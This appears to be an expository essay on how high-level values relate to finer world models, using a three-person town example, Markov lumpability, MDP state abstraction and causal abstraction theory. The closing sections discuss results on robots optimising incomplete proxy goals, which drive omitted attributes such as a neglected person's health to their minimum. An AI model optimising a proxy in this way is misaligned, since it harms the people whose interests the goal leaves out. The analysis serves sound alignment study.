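# Values at different levels of abstraction: what a high-level value leaves open and how it can be extended to other levels

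## What it means to value something at a high level

A person can be happy under an enormous number of arrangements of the atoms in their body. Even if only a hundred atoms mattered and each could sit in one of two places, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, about 10³⁰, and a great many of them could go with the same mood. Someone who wants to be happy wants their actual arrangement to be one in which they are happy, with no preference among those arrangements.

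Much of what people care about has this form. Health and the prosperity of a city are both summaries of a vast amount of physical detail, and very different details can produce the same summary (philosophers call this multiple realisability). People could hardly value things in any other way. A hand consists of quarks, but, as Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in his essay *Angry Atoms*, nobody could picture all of them at once and see that they are the hand. People start with wishes about hands and moods, and most of them never think about quarks at all.

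The missing detail starts to matter when someone acts. A doctor treats particular patients, not "public health", and any plan that serves a high-level value also settles many things that the value leaves open. A related difficulty arises between agents who describe the world differently. *Values*, an introductory page on agent foundations (the theory of what an agent is), describes AI alignment as the problem of making an AI system's values sufficiently similar to those of humans, although the two will certainly have different pictures of the world.

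### The basic terms

A world model, also called an ontology, is an agent's representation of what exists, what state it is in and how it changes. It consists of variables, such as a particular person's health, each of which can take several values. When one model is finer than another, a low-level state assigns a value to every variable in the finer model, and a high-level variable belongs to the coarser one. Several lower-level variables together determine the high-level variable's value, and it has fewer possible values than they have combinations of values. For example, the state of a person's brain determines their mood, and there are far fewer moods than brain states.

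A coarse-graining is the function that sends each low-level state to its high-level description. Write X for the set of low-level states, Y for the set of high-level descriptions and f for the function. Then

y = f(x)

means that y is the description of the low-level state x. The equivalence class of y is the set of all low-level states that share that description, that is, every x with f(x) = y. Each low-level state falls into exactly one class, so the classes divide up X with no overlap and nothing left over. And because Y has fewer members than X, at least one class must contain more than one state.

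Since f is a function, one low-level state cannot have two different descriptions at the same higher level. On this picture, two people who differ in mood must also differ in some underlying detail, though people who differ in detail can share a mood. Philosophers call this one-way dependence supervenience. Christian List's *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (2022) builds a general framework for levels in which supervenience is one of the main relations. *Extending List's Levels*, by Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz, restates his definition of a system of levels as a collection of levels with an ordering that is reflexive (every level supervenes on itself) and transitive (if A supervenes on B and B on C, then A supervenes on C). The levels don't have to form a single ladder. List's framework covers both levels of description and levels of reality, but a theory of values can use levels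 of description alone, because what an agent values depends on how the agent represents the world.

An abstraction hierarchy is a series of world models, each a coarse-graining of the one before. Most of the literature on moving values between levels assumes that the levels form such a hierarchy, though this is a special case.

The last term is the utility function, which gives each state a number, higher for states the agent prefers. *Values* treats it as the standard way to represent values, but also as an idealisation, since most things we might call agents will not have one. *Values* adds that an agent's values have to refer to its own world model, which is an enormously reduced and probably lossy representation of the world. Every value anyone holds is therefore already high-level relative to some finer description, and "low-level" can only mean the finest level in use. If an agent values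 happiness, which is a state of the agent, its world model also has to contain the agent itself.

### A town of three people

For example, a town has three inhabitants, Alice, Bob and Carol, each either well (1) or unwell (0). A state lists their digits in that order, so 110 means that Alice and Bob are well and Carol is not. Level 0 has eight such states. Level 1 keeps only the number of people who are well, which is the sum of the three digits. Level 2 keeps only whether a majority is well, which is true when that number is 2 or 3.

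| Majority well? (level 2) | Number well (level 1) | States (level 0) | Size of the level 1 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 111 | 1 |
| Yes | 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 3 |
| No | 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 3 |
| No | 0 | 000 | 1 |

At level 1 the classes have sizes 1, 3, 3 and 1. At level 2 there are two classes of four. The number of possible states halves at each step, from eight to four to two, so identifying the town's state takes three yes-or-no answers at level 0, two at level 1 and one at level 2.

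The classes at level 1 differ in size, so the amount of missing detail depends on the description as well as the level. If all three people are well, the state must be 111, but if only two are well, it could be any of three states.

This ladder is also only one of many. Someone could describe the town by whether Alice is well, which again gives two classes of four. Neither this description nor the number of people who are well can always be worked out from the other, so neither is a coarse-graining of the other. There are 4,140 ways to sort eight states into classes, including the two trivial ones (each state alone, or all of them together), and most would be useless.

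Now suppose that the mayor cares only about how many people are well, and let v(k) be the utility the mayor gives to a count of k. At level 0 the mayor's utility function is then

u(x) = v(f(x)),

and it has the same value throughout each class: 110, 101 and 011 all get v(2). Alice's mother, who cares only about Alice, gives 110 and 101 a higher number than 011, and no function of the count can reproduce her preferences. So the idea of a high-level value has an exact form. A value is high-level with respect to a given coarse-graining when it is constant on every one of that coarse-graining's classes. The mother's value fails this test for the count and passes it for the description "Alice is well".

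An agent that values every state in a class equally can let the world change within that class. If Bob falls ill on the day Carol recovers, the town moves from 110 to 101 and the mayor is as satisfied as before. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, makes the same observation on a larger scale in *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* (2023). An agent that wanted the universe to be full of paperclips would have no reason to freeze them, since they would still be paperclips if they orbited one another and their particles kept moving. He argues that an agent with the goal of a good world for humanity could likewise let people change, form new relationships and reorganise their societies, as long as the world stayed within the very large class of good worlds. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on where the boundary of that class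 lies.

The utilities have to be numbers, not just a ranking, because agents rarely know which state an action will bring about. Suppose the mayor must choose between a plan that leaves exactly two people well and a plan with equal chances of leaving three well or none. If v(k) = k, the safe plan is worth 2 and the gamble 1.5. If v(k) = k², the safe plan is worth 4 and the gamble 4.5. Both functions rank the four counts in the same order, but they lead to opposite choices.

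### Ruthenis's sketch of the hierarchy

The paperclip example comes from a longer argument in which Ruthenis tries to explain how values at one level relate to values at another. He starts from an agent whose preferences concern different levels, take different forms (some are rules about actions, others are goals), and often conflict. The agent could in principle search its whole world model for plans that satisfy them all, but that would take far too much computation. It would do better to work out simpler versions of its values once and store them. Ruthenis requires that the agent still rank its possible actions as it would have ranked them before, given enough time to think. He gives the steps for moving between levels in his essay and again, in much the same words, in a comment under Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023), an essay on how an agent's scattered values might turn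 into simpler and broader ones.

The agent starts with a low-level model E₀ that has n₀ variables, which could be atoms or everyday objects. From it the agent derives a simpler model E₁ with n₁ variables, each a function f of some set of variables in E₀. The agent then repeats the step to get E₂, E₃ and so on up to the most abstract model, E_Ω. Ruthenis requires each model to have far fewer variables than the one below. One of his examples goes from people to social groups, countries and civilisation, and the other from atoms to molecules, large objects and astronomical objects. The three-person town fits this loosely, since its number of variables falls from three at level 0 to one at level 1 and stays at one at level 2. But its number of possible states falls at every step, and the argument depends on this because it guarantees that high-level states correspond to classes of low-level ones.

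So far the sketch consists of definitions and the assumption that a suitable series of models exists. Moving down the hierarchy requires something new. Applying f moves up it, but f has no inverse, since several low-level states can share one description. Ruthenis instead uses P(low | high), a probability distribution over the low-level variables given the state of the high-level one. He writes it f⁻¹, which is a little confusing because that symbol normally stands for an inverse or for the class of low-level states that share a description. For example, he asks how happy his grandmother is likely to be if the world economy is in a certain state.

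The distribution depends on the agent's beliefs and is not given by f. Suppose again that two people in the town are well. An agent who initially thought all eight states equally likely would give 110, 101 and 011 a probability of one third each. Suppose another agent knows that Alice and Bob are each well 90 per cent of the time and that Carol, who has a chronic illness, is well only 20 per cent of the time, all independently. Before the count is known, this agent gives 110 a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, and 101 and 011 a probability of 0.018 each. Once the count is known, these are divided by their total, 0.684, which gives about 95 per cent for 110 and under 3 per cent for each of the others. The two agents agree about which states belong to which class but disagree about how likely each state in this class is, and that can be enough to make them value the same high-level state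 differently.

Ruthenis uses this distribution to move a utility function up a level. Under his rule, the utility of a high-level state is the expected utility of the low-level states that could underlie it, or u′(high) = E[u(low) | high]. He concedes that there are "a ton of complications" and offers the expression only as the core idea. An agent that often thinks at the higher level would store u′ and use it directly. Since the higher level has fewer variables, several stored values will tend to merge, as when a liking for Bob and a liking for Alice become a liking for people. Ruthenis thinks it plausible that only one valued variable remains at the top level, something like human flourishing. He separately conjectures that different people's values converge there.

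The merged value is supposed to remain a convenience. In his comment on Ngo's essay, Ruthenis imagines an agent who loves only Alice and Bob and who plans on the scale of world politics. That agent might well work to improve the whole human economy, but only for their sake. He thinks people often lose track of this difference, and that those who spend most of their time reasoning at a large scale drift towards caring about the large-scale thing for its own sake.

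All of this is an outline in a forum post, with no proofs and no data about how people reason. Its largest assumption is that the agent already has the right stack of models. Ruthenis took up that problem in a later work, *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, which discusses what procedure could turn each complete low-level history of an imagined universe into its shortest well-structured description.

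### What the definitions leave unsettled

Someone who says that they want most of the town to be well has given no reason to prefer any of the four states in which most of the town is well over the others. The formula u(x) = v(f(x)) represents this person as indifferent among those states. Yet most people who said this would prefer 111 to 110 if asked, which suggests that they had not considered the question and that the formula wrongly represents them as indifferent.

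A value defined at one level may have to be applied at another. Alice's mother may know only the count of people who are well, and she then needs some way to decide how good a count of two is for her purposes. The mayor has to go from the count to individual people. If Bob and Carol are both ill and there is one dose of medicine, giving it to either raises the count by one. Ruthenis describes the move downwards as the same process in the other direction, but a value that depends only on the count does not determine who should get the dose.

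The discussion so far holds the world model fixed, but real agents learn, and the levels themselves can change. *Values* warns that some changes to a world model may leave the old utility function meaningless, with no sensible way to update it, which is usually called an ontological crisis. Ngo makes a similar point against Ruthenis, arguing that finding a higher-level concept often alters the lower-level ones, as when Darwin's theory changed what people meant by calling an organism well fitted to its environment. Ruthenis replies that Ngo conflates two problems, since an agent with a perfect world model would never face such a crisis but would still have to translate its values between levels. Ruthenis seems right that the two are distinct, but no human has a perfect world model. Suppose the town's doctor discovers that Bob, whom everybody counts as well, carries an infection that causes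 no symptoms but can make others ill. The old model can only assign Bob a 1 or a 0, and it provides no way to decide which he should now have.

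## When a coarse-grained model is faithful to the finer one

The town has not changed so far, but a world model also represents how things change. Someone who describes the town by the number of people who are well will want to forecast that number without finding out who those people are. Any way of sorting the eight states into classes gives a coarse-graining, but most coarse-grainings make such forecasts go wrong. A coarse-graining is faithful if its high-level model predicts correctly without the discarded detail. An agent that values a high-level variable needs a faithful coarse-graining because it has to predict how its actions will affect that variable, and with an unfaithful one it must keep going back to the finer model.

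### Forecasting from the summary alone

Suppose that each week a well person falls ill with probability 0.1 and an ill person recovers with probability 0.1, independently of everyone else. The town is then a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for its next state depend only on its present state.

A Markov chain is lumpable for a given set of classes if the summary behaves as a Markov chain too. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, who introduced the idea in the early 1960s, also found the exact condition for it, which *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates. For any two classes A and B, every state in A must have the same total probability of moving into B. In symbols, whenever f(x) = f(x′),

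P(next state in B | x) = P(next state in B | x′) for every class B.

The condition applies only to the total probability of reaching each class. From 110 the town is much more likely to stay at 110 than to move to 011, and from 011 it is much more likely to stay at 011 than to move to 110. This difference doesn't matter as long as both states have the same total probability of reaching the class "two people well".

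The count passes. Starting from 110, three people are well next week only if Alice and Bob stay well and Carol recovers, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Two are well if nobody changes (0.729), or if Carol recovers while either Alice or Bob falls ill (0.009 each), which makes 0.747. The states 101 and 011 give the same numbers, since they differ from 110 only in the names. The full model at the level of the count is therefore a table of four rows:

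| Number well now | 3 next week | 2 next week | 1 next week | 0 next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.243 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.747 | 0.163 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.163 | 0.747 | 0.081 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.243 | 0.729 |

A model that tracks only whether a majority is well is not faithful. From 111, a majority stays well if at most one person falls ill, which has probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972. From 110, the probability is 0.081 + 0.747 = 0.828. Both states belong to the same class, so no single probability of staying in that class is correct for both.

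An observer who sees only whether there is a majority can then improve the forecast by remembering earlier weeks. If the town has been running for a long time and a majority has only just formed, it will last another week with probability 0.84. If there was also a majority the week before, the probability is 0.87, because 111 has become more likely. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) studies groupings that become predictable once the observer keeps a fixed number of past steps. Grouping by majority is not one of them, because each further week of unbroken majority raises the probability slightly, towards a limit of about 0.88. Merging the states of a Markov chain typically destroys the Markov property, as *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes.

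Two agents who know that two people in the town are well may disagree about which two. If the count is lumpable and they accept the same account of how the town changes, they will still make identical forecasts of the count, because Kemeny and Snell's condition gives strong lumpability, which holds for every initial distribution over the low-level states. *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* distinguishes this from weak lumpability, which requires only that some initial distribution makes the summary a Markov chain. Agents can therefore rely on a summary that is only weakly lumpable if they have the right beliefs about the low-level states, but not otherwise.

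The count is faithful because the three people are interchangeable. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* generalizes this argument and illustrates it with the weather in the Land of Oz, where swapping rain and snow leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so one can merge them into "bad weather". The symmetry breaks if Carol has her chronic illness again and stays well from one week to the next with probability only 0.6, while everything else is as before. A majority then survives with probability 0.828 from 110 but 0.582 from 011, so the count, defined as before, is no longer faithful.

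In 1997 the computer scientists Dean and Givan published an algorithm that repairs any unfaithful description by finding the coarsest faithful refinement of its classes. Methods of this kind repeatedly split every class whose members differ in their chance of reaching some class, until no class needs splitting. In the original town, where everyone is interchangeable, "majority" splits into 111 and the three states with two people well, and "no majority" splits into 000 and the three states with one person well. The four resulting classes correspond to the number of people who are well, so someone who cares only about whether most people are well still has to keep track of how many are.

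### Actions and rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) extends a Markov chain with a reward at each step and actions that affect the probabilities of the next state. For MDPs, Dean and Givan require the lumpability condition to hold separately for every action.

How the agent describes its actions also matters. Suppose a dose of medicine guarantees that whoever takes it is well next week. If the mayor gives it to Bob, the chance that all three are well next week is 0.81 from 101, where Bob is the one who is ill, but 0.09 from 110, where Carol is. The number of well people is therefore not enough to predict the result of "give the dose to Bob", but it is enough for "give the dose to someone who is ill", which leads to three well people with probability 0.81 from each of the three states where two are well. An agent that thinks in counts needs actions that don't mention names, and somebody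 else has to supply the name.

Rewards represent what the agent values, which a description can omit even when it predicts perfectly. The count of well people predicts future counts as accurately as the full state does, but it doesn't show whether Alice is well, which is what her mother cares about. A more extreme case is whether the count is odd or even. This description is also lumpable, because the count switches between odd and even exactly when one person or all three change condition, which has probability 0.244 from every state. It is as coarse as "majority or not" and perfectly faithful, but it groups three well people with one, so it is no use to anyone who cares about health. "Majority or not" might capture exactly what some voters want, but it is not a faithful model.

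In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) organized proposals for merging states into a single scheme of five grades, from most to least demanding, in which each grade implies those below it. A policy is a rule that selects an action in every state. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then follows a given policy.

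| Grade | What all states in a class must share | Is the best policy in the abstract model also best in the full one? |
|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | Reward and chance of moving to each class, for every action | Yes |
| Q^π-irrelevance | The value of every action, under every policy | Yes |
| Q*-irrelevance | The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| a*-irrelevance | A best action and its value | Yes |
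| π*-irrelevance | A best action | Not always |

The last grade can fail even though the same action is best in every state of a class, because those states can still differ in value. Suppose rest is the best treatment for both the mild and the severe form of an infection, so a model merges them into "needs rest". The model prescribes correctly for anyone who is already ill. Now suppose a healthy person has been exposed and can take a vaccine. Without it they will get the severe form, a loss of 10. With it they will get the mild form, a loss of 2, plus 1 for the vaccine itself, so taking it is better. But in the merged model both choices lead to "needs rest", which has a single average loss, so the vaccine appears only to add a loss of 1. The a*-irrelevance grade prevents this error because the two forms of the infection have different values and so can't share a class.

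The grades below model-irrelevance can be coarser because they rely on a particular reward function. An agent that cared about nothing could merge all states into one and still act optimally. If it later came to care about something, its model would be useless, whereas a model that predicts the count would still predict it whatever anyone wants. An agent whose values may change, or that serves several people, therefore has a reason to keep more detail than its present values require.

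All five grades require exact equality, but in practice hardly any two situations are exactly alike. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) relaxes equality to similarity, merging states whose optimal action values, or whose rewards and transitions, are close. Behaviour then remains near-optimal, with known bounds on the loss.

### Setting a high-level variable

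Philosophers and statisticians met the same problem when they asked what happens if someone intervenes to set a high-level variable to a chosen value. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Spirtes and Scheines, gives the standard example, in which researchers find that people with high cholesterol have more heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

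In the example's invented figures, HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when one is high and the other low. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no definite effect. Depending on the diet, it could cut the risk far below the population average, which works out at 0.48 from these figures, or raise it far above. Among people who happen to have medium total cholesterol, the rate would be 0.61, but this is an average weighted by how common the two combinations are, so it is not the right prediction for either.

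Spirtes and Scheines point out that a randomised trial would not reveal this problem. It would give a clear number, with no sign that reaching the same total in another way would have given a completely different one. They consider it more honest to report the whole range, or "can't tell". One could also assign probabilities to the underlying combinations, much as Ruthenis does with P(low | high).

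They then change the example so that the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 for low, medium and high. Setting the total to medium now gives a risk of 0.3 however it is done. But a second disease in the example depends on HDL alone, with probability 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low, so the effect of setting the total on that disease is still indefinite. Whether a summary is faithful can therefore depend on the question. Since an agent's values determine which questions it needs answered, faithfulness for that agent depends partly on its values.

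Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, turned the lesson into a general definition. Each of the two models comes with a set of permitted interventions, and a function ω pairs each low-level intervention i with a high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every permitted i,

f(P_low after i) = P_high after ω(i).

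On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then summarise the resulting distribution over outcomes. On the right, we summarise the intervention first and then apply it to the coarse model. Both must give the same distribution. Every high-level intervention must also correspond to at least one low-level intervention, so that it can be carried out.

Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to preserve the order in which interventions extend one another. Suppose that X₁ equals 1 unless someone changes it, and that the summary is X₁ + X₂. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes it 0. In the detailed model, the agent can take the second step while keeping the first. A coarse model might describe these steps as "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0", which contradict each other. The requirement rules out such a model, even if it predicts the result of each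 step correctly.

One of their theorems gives a condition under which averages can replace individual variables in a linear model. If each of n causes has the same total influence a on m effects, then the average effect depends on the average cause with coefficient an/m, regardless of which individual values produce that average. (The original paper gives a/m, which later work corrected.) LDL and HDL violate this condition because their influences have opposite signs. A hierarchy of models can also be checked one step at a time, because if each step is an exact transformation, so is the transformation from the bottom level to the top.

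This definition is too permissive. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show that if the only permitted intervention is to do nothing, and one background situation has all the probability, then two unrelated models can each be an exact transformation of the other. They respond by requiring the match to hold for every probability distribution over background situations. In another of their examples, a model in which X₁ causes X₂ and a model in which the two are independent count as transformations of each other if the modeller may match "set X₁" in one with "set both to the same value" in the other. So Beckers and Halpern derive ω from the coarse-graining instead of letting the modeller choose it.

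In the town, making Alice well leaves four states possible (111, 110, 101 and 100), with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 1. No intervention on the count leaves exactly the values 1, 2 and 3 open, so by their rule "make Alice well" has no counterpart at the level of the count. Setting all three people's conditions does have one. Beckers and Halpern give a larger example with 99 voters in three groups and two campaign advertisements that may sway them. The coarse model keeps the advertisements but replaces the individual votes with each group's total, and the overall count with which side won. Running an advertisement is therefore an intervention in both models, while changing voter 3's vote is possible only in the detailed one.

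The voter example illustrates what Beckers and Halpern call a constructive abstraction, in which every high-level variable summarises its own separate cluster of low-level variables. They expect this to be the usual case in practice. They also define strong abstraction, where every intervention on the high-level variables is meaningful, and conjecture that, apart from some technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents strong abstractions that are not constructive. Beckers and Halpern never spelled out their technical conditions, so it is hard to say whether these examples refute the conjecture, but they suggest that a high-level variable needn't have its own separate cluster. This would allow for variables like happiness and prosperity, which depend on overlapping facts.

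### Faithfulness by degrees

Scientists rarely have exact abstractions. The ideal gas law is slightly wrong about every real gas. Researchers who derived high-level variables from wind and sea temperatures in the Pacific found one state that matched El Niño, but their model only approximated what happened. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, discuss both cases and measure how far a model is from being an exact abstraction. They compare the results of the two routes from a low-level intervention to a high-level outcome and find the greatest distance between them across all permitted interventions and background situations. If that distance is at most α, the coarse model is an α-approximate abstraction. When α = 0, this is the same as the exact definition.

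The same idea lets us compare the earlier failures by the size of their largest errors. If a model gives every majority the same chance of surviving the week, the best value is 0.9, halfway between 0.828 and 0.972, and the error is never more than 0.072. The best single value for medium cholesterol is 0.45, which is wrong by 0.35. That error is too large to accept, though many people would accept the majority model for rough planning.

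Judging an abstraction by its worst case can be too strict. In principle, a room could meet a thermostat setting of 70°F with one scorching corner and ice everywhere else, but a heater with a fan won't produce that. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define a version that weights each way of carrying out an intervention by its likelihood. This is sensible for heaters, but the abstraction is then only as good as the assumption about how people or machines will act. A search for unusual plans could find exactly the cases given negligible weight.

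They let the user choose the measure of distance. In one of their examples, a researcher who has no interest in height gives errors about height a weight of zero. The choice is partly a value judgement, so Alice's mother and the mayor could agree on every probability in the town and still disagree about whether a model is good enough.

More recent work has mostly kept these definitions and made them more flexible, without dropping the basic requirement that the two routes agree. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) goes furthest. It gives an algorithm that builds a high-level model even when low-level states with the same description have different effects, which the usual condition rules out, and proves that the result agrees with the low-level model on every question one can ask at the high level. This seems to solve the cholesterol problem only partly. Any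 such model that gives a single answer for medium cholesterol must assume some mixture of the two combinations, and a doctor whose diet produces a different mixture will get a different result. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) treats any map onto the high-level states as an abstraction and reserves the word "consistent" for those with zero error, while *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) tests an error measure on simulated systems.

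### Why levels can branch

A system can have several faithful descriptions that don't fit on a single ladder from fine to coarse. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) notes that one Markov chain can have several valid lumpings. In the town, the count is one and "Alice is well" is another, since she keeps her condition with probability 0.9 whatever happens to the others.

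The only level above both of these descriptions is the trivial one that makes no distinctions. Any description that could be worked out from each of these two descriptions alone would have to treat 111 and 100 alike, because Alice is well in both, and 100 and 010 alike, because one person is well in both. Links like these connect all eight states. Real systems can also be summarised in ways that don't determine each other. For example, an economist can summarise a country by region or by industry.

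So the mayor and Alice's mother can each have a perfectly faithful model of what they care about and never meet by moving upwards. This counts against reading Ruthenis's single valued variable at the top of the hierarchy as a consequence of good modelling. Something else would have to select the branch, such as the agents' interests or the structure of the world. (Research on natural latents pursues the second possibility.)

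The mayor and the mother can both use a finer model that records Alice's condition and the number of well people among Bob and Carol. This model has six classes instead of eight, is lumpable, and determines what each of them wants to know. But they can't set their two variables independently. If the mayor gets the count to three, Alice is also well, and if Alice is ill, the count can be at most two. Beckers and Halpern have a parallel case in a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, described by the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two numbers can never differ by more than 2,500, and fixing one can restrict the other.

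## What a high-level value leaves open

With a faithful model, the mayor can predict how many people will be well next week, but neither the prediction nor the mayor's value settles who they will be. Since the utility function of a high-level value is constant on each class, the expected utility of a plan depends only on the probability it gives to each high-level description y:

E[u] = Σ P(y) v(y).

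Two plans that give every class the same probability are therefore worth the same, however they spread that probability within the classes.

Suppose the town council cares only whether a majority is well, and assigns a utility of 1 if so and 0 if not. Four states score 1 (111, 110, 101 and 011), and in three of them somebody is unwell. By this measure, a plan certain to cure everyone is no better than one certain to leave only Carol ill.

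In philosophers' terms, whether a majority is well supervenes on who is well, so the state 110 settles whether a majority is well. The fact that a majority is well is multiply realisable, so it leaves four states open.

The council's value is high-level because two states can differ in value only if they differ in whether a majority is well. Supervening on the eight states isn't enough to make a value high-level, since every utility function on those states does that, including Alice's mother's.

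The facts about who is well also don't determine which coarse-graining the council uses or what utility it gives each class, though a finer model that included the councillors' brains might. A value can also depend on facts that the model omits. If the council cared whether Carol took her medicine willingly or was forced to, two towns with the same three digits could differ in value, so the council's value would not supervene on the eight states.

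### Change within the class

Ruthenis sees this looseness as an advantage because a fixed goal doesn't have to stop the world from changing. He compares such a goal to a safety net, which limits how bad things can get.

The town shows how this could work. Suppose again that each person's condition changes with probability 0.1 a week, and that an agent reverses a week's changes whenever they would leave most people ill, and otherwise does nothing. In the long run the town spends a quarter of its time in each of the four states where most people are healthy, so each person is ill a quarter of the time, compared with half without the agent. The agent has to step in about one week in seven. An agent with the finer goal of keeping the town at 111 would have to step in about twice as often, more than one week in four, and nobody's health would ever change.

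Ruthenis was partly responding to *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, in which the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) objected to agents with fixed goals. The blogger's earlier post, *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, describes such an agent as having an outermost loop that directs all of its abilities towards a single final goal, which nothing the agent learns can change. Human goals change over time, and people often welcome this.

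One objection is that a fixed goal can't mature. A child who loves spaceships at eight might love astronautical engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty. A wrapper-mind would acquire the thirty-year-old's knowledge, and far more, but still serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. The other objection is that it isn't enough for a powerful optimiser to share most of your preferences. It pushes things as far as they will go, nostalgebraist argues, so it will probably ruin whatever its goal leaves out.

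Ruthenis is right that a fixed goal doesn't imply a fixed world, but the criterion for belonging to the class never changes. If the townspeople came to think that loneliness mattered as much as illness, the agent would still count only the people who were ill.

Some comments under nostalgebraist's essay go further than Ruthenis does. Charlie Steiner points out that anyone who wants change can write change into the goal. Darcey imagines a paperclip maximiser whose goal doesn't define a paperclip, so that it has to learn from people what one is. It might discover that paperclips are for holding paper together, and therefore that people and paper have to go on existing. The content of its goal can grow in this way while the goal itself stays fixed. Darcey still thinks this agent would be a terrible idea, because people could start calling anything a paperclip and the agent would make that instead.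 Donald Hobson adds that changeable goals are no safer in themselves, since very few of the ways a goal could change resemble human reflection; an agent might, for example, make paperclips until it sees a walrus in a hat and then switch to staples.

So a fixed goal can allow for growth if it refers to something that grows, although the agent then has a reason to influence what people say. None of this answers the objection about extremes, because Ruthenis assumes that the class contains only good worlds, while the objection concerns an agent whose class also contains bad ones.

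### How cost chooses for the agent

An agent with no preference among the members of a class still has to end up in one of them. Suppose it costs 1 unit a week to keep Alice well, 1 to keep Bob well and 3 to keep Carol well, and that the council's agent has a very slight preference for saving money. It maximises

u(x) − εc(x),

where c(x) is the cost of a state and ε is a small positive number. For any ε below one half, the best state is 110. The agent keeps Alice and Bob well every week and Carol ill every week. When the agent only prevented the loss of the majority, illness moved around the town and each person was ill a quarter of the time. The council's utility is 1 in both cases. The preference for saving money can be as slight as you like, because within the class nothing opposes it.

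*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how bad the result can be when a goal omits something that matters. In the paper's model, a person wants more of each of L attributes of the world but can change the world only through a robot. The robot's goal, called the proxy, depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and increases with each of those. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

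Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. If one of them were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final. For example, if Alice, Bob and Carol share a nurse's time and the robot's goal is to make Alice and Bob as healthy as possible, Carol gets no nursing.

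Their example is a system that ranks online content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but the proxy contains only revenue and engagement. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls and, if no attribute can go below zero, ends at about 14.1, with diversity and well-being at zero.

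The loss in this example is modest because the floor is zero. With a low enough floor for a missing attribute, optimising the proxy can eventually bring the person down to any level of utility u or below, however low u is. The main theorem states that this holds for every such proxy if and only if, for every u, the set of states that are possible and worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Given two technical conditions, it is enough to have diminishing returns, where the utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

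### Which assumptions carry the result

The theorem requires that the person wants more of every missing attribute. If they were indifferent to one, the robot could reduce it to its minimum without making them worse off.

The proof also depends on the shared resources. If Carol's care came from a fund that nobody could spend on Alice or Bob, neglecting her would not raise the proxy, so the theorem would no longer guarantee that the robot neglects her. The robot might still do so, since its goal gives it no reason not to.

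The council's goal falls outside the theorem for two reasons. "A majority is well" depends on all three people, so it omits nobody. And once a majority is well, the goal is fully met, so the agent has no reason to take more from Carol. However, the theorem's argument also applies to some goals that include everybody. Suppose health is a continuous quantity, the agent maximises the town's total, and a point of health takes one hour of nursing for Alice or Bob and three for Carol. Taking a point from Carol frees three hours, enough to give Alice three points. The total rises by two, so the agent keeps taking from Carol until her health reaches its minimum, even though the goal gives her health the same weight as anyone else's.

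Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax two more assumptions. If the robot has to keep every attribute missing from the proxy at its starting value, and the proxy matches the person's utility while those attributes stay fixed, then every gain in the proxy is also a gain in the person's utility. But they expect it to remain difficult for the robot to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

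The person can also be allowed to replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot may be wasteful, because it could destroy a great deal of a missing attribute for a tiny gain, and the person can guarantee no more than zero gain, by switching it off at once. If the robot sacrifices missing attributes only when that is needed to increase listed ones, the person can gain for a while by always listing the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. With both changes together, the process converges on the best possible state if the person chooses suitable attributes to list each time. So most of the damage comes from combining an incomplete goal with unrestricted action and no revision.

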